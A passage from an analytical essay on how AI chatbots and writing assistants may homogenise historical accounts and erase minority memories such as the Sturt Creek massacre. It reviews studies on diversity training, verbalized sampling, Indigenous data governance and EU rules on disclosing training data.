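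A test based on fixed statements can also miss the loss of minority accounts. Suppose participants had to judge whether debt contributed to the Santal rebellion and whether the rebels were French. Someone who had read only the economic explanation would get full marks, and so would someone who had also read about Thakur. This may be one reason search gave the British participants no detectable advantage, even though web pages contain a wider range of claims than chatbots' answers.

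Melumad and Yun's measures fit the question of narrowing better, but their topics do not. Gardening advice has few rival interpretations, and people paid to advise an imaginary friend may try less hard than someone tracing a family's past. Later experiments used topics that mattered more to the participants and gave similar results. "Fewer new things" was the participants' own estimate, but the differences in their written advice do not depend on it.

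Research on education is mixed too. *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that linked language models to moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods. The effect probably depends largely on whether students use the model to help them work through a question or to avoid that work.

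### Writing with a Western model

Readers also become sources when they write about what they know. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether a model's defaults enter people's writing about their own culture. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and drafted an email requesting leave. About half of each group received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them by pressing a key.

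The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. The first public figure it suggested was almost always Western, and never the one an Indian participant finally chose. Indian participants often kept typing until the suggestions fitted what they wanted to write. Even so, on average 53 per cent of the text in their essays came from the model, compared with 42 per cent for Americans.

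With AI, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on an embedding measure. Indian essays moved further towards the Americans' unaided writing (d = 0.22) than American essays did towards the Indians' (d = 0.12). A program trained to tell the two nationalities apart was right 90.6 per cent of the time on essays written without AI and 83.5 per cent on those written with it. On the emails alone, which did not mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent.

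The essays on Diwali, a Hindu festival, show what kind of detail can disappear when people write with AI. In an example written without AI, the writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. A writer using AI accepted phrases about joyous celebrations, happiness and warmth, and mentioned oil lamps and fireworks but not the goddess. The second account is accurate but incomplete, like an economic explanation of the Santal rebellion that leaves out Thakur.

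Changes in what people chose to write about were less clear. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays with AI and none without. Christmas was the chosen festival in 3 of 24 Indian essays without AI and 5 of 36 with it, almost the same share. The share of Indian essays about Indian public figures fell from 54 per cent without AI to 44 per cent with it, but in groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

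The evidence that the writing became more alike is stronger, but the size of the effect is hard to judge. The main significance test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although the same 118 people's essays appeared in many pairs, so the result looks more certain than it is. Some similarity is also inevitable when one model supplies about half the words. Agarwal and colleagues show that people put a model's defaults into their writing, but not that people come to believe those defaults or would write the same way the following week.

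A Santal student who accepted a language model's suggestions while writing about the rebellion could publish the standard account under a Santal name, and readers might reasonably take it for the community's own version.

### Agreement that comes from one source

This is how Yasseri's illusion of consensus could arise, with repetitions of one source passing for agreement among many. Suppose there are two rival accounts of how the Santal rebellion began, equally plausible at first, and any independent source has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the right one. If five independent sources agree, the odds in favour of their account are

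(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

If five friends all repeat the same chatbot's answer, it is still only 70 per cent likely to be right. A listener who believes the friends found it out independently would be almost 99 per cent sure of it.

The experiments support the first step. Melumad and Yun found that people's advice became more alike after they read AI summaries, and Agarwal and colleagues found the same for essays written with AI suggestions. But neither team asked whether readers of several of these texts mistook them for independent opinions. Shu and colleagues measured readers' own views, not their estimates of what historians or other people think. None of these experiments tested the further claim that people with a minority view would then keep quiet.

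Some survey evidence suggests that users are cautious about what chatbots tell them. Haner reports that 57 per cent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44 per cent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. People who clicked through from a chatbot were also more likely than search or social media users to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. This caution helps only when people know that a chatbot is involved. They may doubt ChatGPT but still believe a friend, a teacher or a local newspaper that relied on it.

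An impression of consensus can also be correct, as with the existence of gas chambers at Auschwitz, so an experiment on the illusion of consensus would have to include both settled and disputed events. Researchers could show one group of readers five accounts derived from a single chatbot answer and another group five independent accounts that agree, then ask what share of historians they think accept that version. If both groups gave the same estimate even when they could see where the accounts came from, the result would directly support Yasseri's fear.

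### What people remember years later

*The calculator analogy* notes that language models have not existed long enough for longitudinal studies of their long-term effects. The experiments described here measured what people believed or wrote during a study, often after a few minutes of reading or research. A single session cannot show whether a small shift in opinion would vanish within a week, since people forget much of what they read, or build up if the same person met the same framing many times.

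A community's memory is even harder to measure, because it is more than the sum of what individuals recall. People in Jharkhand hear about the Santal rebellion at commemorations, in school and from relatives, and one grandparent who tells the story well may matter more than many chatbot answers. To detect the loss of an oral account like the one from Sturt Creek, researchers would have to find out whether younger people could still tell it, which they can't learn from testing a chatbot's answers.

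To follow such a change, researchers would have to ask people of different ages the same open question, such as why the Santals rebelled, every few years and record where each person learned the answer. They would also need to know what people remembered before using AI. That baseline is becoming harder to collect, since the share of Americans who often see AI summaries rose by 14 percentage points in about a year. Few of them will be able to say later which parts of their historical knowledge came from an AI summary.

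## Trials of ways to widen the answers

People who have heard only the standard account of an event seldom know what else to ask for, so most proposed remedies change the chatbot rather than how people use it. Some remedies draw out accounts that the model can already produce but rarely does, and others add accounts it lacks.

Sturt Creek could need either kind of remedy. In 2008, before the archaeologists' visit, there was hardly anything about the killings for a model to learn. A model trained on today's web may have learned from the archaeologists' article and still leave the massacre out when someone asks about frontier violence in Western Australia. A good remedy would make the chatbot report the testimony, the burnt bone and the remaining doubt, without also making it present deniers' claims about Auschwitz as a respectable second opinion. Researchers have mostly tried their remedies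 on jokes, stories, lists and school exercises, so there is little direct evidence of how they would perform on this test.

### Archives that communities control

The most direct way to add a missing history is to record it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has more than 30 years of digitised recordings, including about 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, according to The Spinoff. A language model can't learn much from audio that nobody has transcribed, and commercial speech recognition transcribed Māori badly, so Te Hiku built its own system from old radio programmes and clips it asked people to record. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, puts the system's accuracy at 92 per cent, better than similar attempts by large technology companies. A press article reposted by Telkom University (2026) puts it at 82 per cent for speech that mixes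 Māori and English.

If these figures are word error rates, the transcript of a 5,000-word testimony in Māori would contain about 400 errors, and that of a bilingual one about 900. Many of the errors could be in the names of people and places, which are rare words and often the most important ones in an account of a killing. Someone who knows the family and the country would still have to correct the transcript.

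A similar tool for the languages spoken around Sturt Creek could turn spoken testimony into text that a chatbot can use. Te Hiku's results show that a community can transcribe its language well with far less data than speech recognition usually needs. The results cover only transcription, so they don't show whether any chatbot now gives fuller answers about Māori history.

The work also takes money and time. New Zealand's government is funding Te Hiku's larger project, Papa Reo, for seven years. *Teaching the machines to speak*, in Indigenous Business Review, reports that the project aims to create a platform where smaller Indigenous communities can build their own language tools and keep control of their data. Another Māori project, a synthetic voice, relies on a year of web hosting and computing power that a Wellington company donated.

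### Why some communities hold their histories back

Outsiders have often taken Indigenous knowledge without consent, payment or credit, so an offer to preserve a people's history for AI can look like more of the same. Some communities also object to separating an account from the people who can vouch for it. Shedlock told The Spinoff that knowledge changes meaning when nobody in the community has confirmed that it is right and truthful. He also said that information about a family or tribe is collective, and that the idea of one person owning it is European. On this view, one elder's signature may not be enough for consent.

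The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued in 2019, turn such concerns into rules for handling data. They respond to the open data movement, whose FAIR principles ask that data be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* objects that these aims make sharing easier but ignore history and differences in power. The letters of CARE stand for:

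- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
- Authority to control: they should govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should show how this supports Indigenous self-determination.
- Ethics.

Under the second principle, the descendants could refuse an AI company's request to use an archive of testimony from Sturt Creek. Under the third, a company whose request they accepted would have to tell them what it had done with the recordings.

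Te Hiku puts similar ideas into a contract. People who contribute recordings keep ownership of them, and its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, outside partners must accept the licence. A licence is easier to enforce against a partner than against a crawler that copies material online, which is one reason to keep material offline. The makers of the synthetic voice, modelled on a Māori woman named Katipa, have not released it publicly. Keegan, the researcher responsible, is discussing its future with Katipa's three tribes and thinks that they, rather than the university, should be its guardians.

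Community archives could therefore pass the first half of the Sturt Creek test, but only if the descendants agree. If they refused, a chatbot could still tell users that the descendants have their own account and where to ask about it. Archives are not enough to pass the second half, because deniers run them too, so the chatbot still has to judge who is vouching for a document and on what evidence. ChatGPT once sent the historian Waddington to a neo-Nazi edition of a children's book as if it were a scholarly resource.

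### Training that rewards variety

Preference tuning tends to favour familiar answers, so several research teams have changed what the training rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) sorts a model's answers to one prompt into groups with the same meaning. The training then rewards answers that are both good and different from the rest. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) measures difference with embeddings instead, using the determinant of a table of similarities. For two answers with similarity s, this is

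diversity = 1 − s²

Two identical answers score 0, and two unrelated ones score 1. The paper reports much more variety with no loss of quality in summarising, storytelling, reasoning and following instructions. It measured quality by the reward each answer earned in training, not by checking historical facts.

Embeddings also measure disagreement poorly. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between a sentence and its denial, which would give a diversity score of only 0.12. Two paragraphs that blame debt for the Santal rebellion in contrasting styles might have a similarity of 0.7, which would give a score of 0.51. A model could therefore get most of the reward by varying only its style.

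*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same problem with other training methods. The researchers compared models' mathematics problems and essay feedback with work by curriculum writers and teachers. Plain calculation made up 49 per cent of the human-written mathematics problems but 81 per cent of those models wrote when asked directly. The researchers then trained two small models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on the human material. The embedding scores improved by 16 to 21 per cent on average, depending on the method. But calculating and constructing (drawing a graph, for instance) still made up 96 per cent of the mathematics problems, and the other seven types made up 4 per cent.

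Accuracy often suffered as well. After one kind of training, only 76 per cent of the larger model's mathematics problems were solvable. After the other, only 75 per cent of both models' feedback comments were accurate and relevant enough to accept. At a similar rate, about a quarter of newly worded paragraphs on debt and rents would be faulty.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* is more encouraging. It measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same question match, and divides the model's figure by the human one:

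R = (chance that two model answers match) / (chance that two human answers match)

Suppose historians gave debt as the main cause of the Santal rebellion 50 per cent of the time, rents 30 per cent and Thakur's command 20 per cent. Two of their answers would match with a probability of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model gave the same causes 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.665, and R, the model's probability divided by the historians', would be 1.75. The study trained four models with about two to four billion parameters on answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey answers, all four came close to 1, the human level.

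A ratio of 1 does not show that the answers are right. A model that dropped Thakur and gave an invented cause 20 per cent of the time would match the historians' variety. Whom the model imitates matters even more. If 5 per cent of a surveyed population denied a genocide, a model that copied the population would deny it in about 5 per cent of its answers. For history, the training examples would have to come from people who know the evidence, including the descendants in a case like Sturt Creek.

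### Training for several reasonable views

Another approach is to train a model to give several views in one answer. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models trained on particular communities and another model to combine their replies. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present all the views itself. This is simpler, but the community models may be more useful for minority histories because each can add knowledge that the main model lacks.

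*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that a system can look more pluralistic just by generating more views, including unsupported ones. It therefore pairs coverage, the share of all valid views that a model gives, with a second measure:

validity = valid views given / all views given

Suppose a full answer on Sturt Creek has four parts: the testimony, the burnt bone, the doubt about whether the bone is human, and the absence of a written record. A chatbot that mentions only the missing record has a coverage of 0.25 and a validity of 1. One that gives all four parts but adds, without evidence, that the descendants invented the story has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.8. A developer who averaged the two would prefer the second chatbot, by 0.9 to 0.625. To pass the test, a model would have to be scored with a separate penalty for denial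 that extra coverage can't offset.

The results also depend on who draws up the list of valid views, as the survey acknowledges. A panel of academic historians in 2008 would probably have left the Sturt Creek testimony off the list, and a model that mentioned it would then have lost marks for validity. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the related question of who decides what counts as reasonable, and recommends attaching each view to the social role of the people who hold it instead of listing anonymous alternatives. For example, a model would write "descendants of the survivors report" rather than "some people believe", so that readers know whose account it is.

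### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling needs no training. The user adds an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" before the question. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it, argue that a preference-tuned model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke. They argue that the most typical reply to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a spread that roughly reflects what the model learned before preference tuning.

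In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. In a test closer to history, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 40 factual questions that each had at least 20 correct answers, and collected 100 responses per question. When asked directly to name an American state, Claude gave only two different states and named California 95 times. With verbalized sampling, it gave 20 states and named California five times.

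On average, direct questions produced 10 per cent of the correct answers and verbalized sampling produced 67 per cent. A plain request for a list, without probabilities, produced 64 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from asking for more than one answer. Kirsten and colleagues also found, in experiments with famous names, that asking for alternatives helps.

Later tests of asking for probabilities have been less favourable. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their own prompt, which asked for all possible answers, with a version that also asked for probabilities. The table shows coverage after 50 answers. For the open-ended questions, the score also reflects quality, and 100 per cent would require 200 different answers of the highest quality, so 50 answers could score at most 25 per cent.

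| Questions | Model | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of correct answers | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Fixed set of correct answers | GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Open-ended | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Open-ended | GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% |

Zhang and colleagues' original prompt did worse still with GPT-4o, covering 68.6 per cent of the fixed answers. A matching prompt without probabilities covered 68.1 per cent, so the wording of the request seems to have mattered more than the probabilities. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and also found that a plain list often did better than verbalized sampling and other published methods.

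Asking for lists can also reduce accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the share of correct responses fell from almost 100 per cent with direct questions to 96 per cent with either kind of list. At that rate, a list of 20 would contain nearly one wrong answer on average. On 300 harder factual questions, however, the answer the model rated most probable was right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for direct questions, so the method did not make the model's best guess less accurate.

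On one set of open questions, asking for every answer at once also cut the typical length of an answer by about two-thirds compared with asking for one, and answers further down the list were worse. For Sturt Creek, a line that said only "a massacre" would leave out the evidence that makes the testimony credible.

### What a probability means in a list of histories

A user who asked for five accounts of Sturt Creek with probabilities might well see the testimony, if the model had learned it. But the number beside each account would estimate how likely the model is to generate that account, which depends largely on how often similar text appeared in training. A reader could easily mistake that number for the chance that the account is true. A model might give "no massacre took place" 60 per cent because so many documents on the district never mention one.

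Zhang and colleagues increase variety further by asking only for answers below a chosen probability, but this method cannot distinguish neglected accounts from false ones. In a list of explanations for the Santal rebellion, it could bring out Thakur's command. The same request about Auschwitz would make Holocaust denial more likely to appear, because denial is also among the less probable answers.

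Geng and colleagues' dice-based method, Gacha Decoding, makes this problem worse. The model first identifies the choices that will shape its answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. It then lists options for each choice, and a random number generator picks one. With 256 responses per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, this gave about seven times as much variety as asking directly, at a similar quality. Variety roughly halved when the model made the "random" choices itself instead of using the generator.

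Giving every listed answer an equal chance works for a horror story but is dangerous in a history lesson. If the model listed two options for Sturt Creek, a massacre and no massacre, half of its users would read that there was no massacre. If it listed denial among four accounts of Auschwitz, a quarter would read the denial. The researchers designed the method for creative and exploratory tasks and did not test it on historical facts. A safer version could randomize only which well-supported aspect the model explains first.

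These prompts can only draw on what a model can already produce. In Tan and colleagues' study, verbalized sampling and a similar prompt cut the share of plain calculation from 81 to 64 per cent, still well above the human share of 49 per cent. The neglected kinds of problem, such as analysing someone else's reasoning, stayed about as rare. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing the languages used in a model's reasoning drew out more cultural knowledge. That may help with a history written about in Russian or Bengali, but much less with one told mainly in an Aboriginal language that has little text online.

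Retrieval can supply information the model lacks, and it widened answers in Wright and colleagues' comparison with search. In the Sturt Creek case, retrieval would pass the first half of the test if the system could open the archaeologists' article, which Gemini could not cite in late 2025. Consulting several models also helps a little, but only if one of them has learned the missing account.

### Showing disagreement on the screen

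An app could show users that accounts differ without being asked. Tan and colleagues cite one such proposal, Khan and Wester's *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), which presents a "consensus-aware interaction technique" to counter homogenisation. There is still no direct evidence that an interface widens what people learn about the past, but studies of searching and reading suggest what a good design would need.

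Links alone would reach few readers, since only about one person in four clicked on any when a version of ChatGPT supplied them. The disagreement has to be visible in the answer, as it often is in the short extracts on a page of search results. For Sturt Creek, an app could attach each part of the account to the people who give it, in line with the advice in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*:

| Who gives it | What they report | Basis |
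|---|---|---|
| Descendants | Killers shot many of their ancestors and burnt the bodies | Testimony from a man and his son who escaped |
| Archaeologists | People kept a very hot fire going at the site | Burnt bone and X-ray analysis; human origin likely but not certain |
| Written records | No mention of the killings | A police diary with four days missing |

This display would show readers the testimony and why the written record is weak evidence against it. For this to work, the model must already have or retrieve all three accounts and correctly describe what each is based on.

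The same layout would be a mistake for Auschwitz, because a table with one row for historians and another for deniers looks like a balanced dispute, whatever the text in the last column. When the evidence contradicts a claim, the app should put the finding first and mention the denial only to answer it. Someone still has to judge the evidence to decide which format each question gets. A table also takes up space and attention, and most people who ask for a date do not want one.

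A trial could randomly assign readers to a normal paragraph or to the new display, for both events. It would measure whether more readers of the new display could describe the Sturt Creek testimony a week later, and whether any had become less sure about the gas chambers. The display would fail if it improved recall of the testimony but also increased doubt about the gas chambers.

### What the law reaches

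The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), says a summary should give an overview of the data, list the main collections and explain other sources. The summaries are meant to provide transparency, and the notice, as quoted by PYMNTS, mentions helping people with legitimate interests, such as rightsholders.

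This could help a community exercise the control that the CARE principles call for. If a company listed an Aboriginal sound archive among its main collections, the archive's owners would learn of it and could object. Researchers could also see whether a developer had used any large collection in a neglected language.

A summary at this level of detail would not show whether one article about Sturt Creek had passed the filters, let alone whether the model could recall it. A company only has to describe its training data, so it can comply even if that data leaves out most of the world's oral history. The summary also would not show which documents a chatbot retrieves when it answers.

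Other rules deal with the answers themselves, but unevenly. The American order on federal AI has a clause on uncertainty that would support an honest answer about Sturt Creek, but the order applies only to AI that the government buys. China's rules protect the official account, and French prosecutors could act on Grok's post because it denied a genocide. None of these rules would require a company to act if its chatbot described the Western Australian frontier without mentioning the people who died at Sturt Creek.
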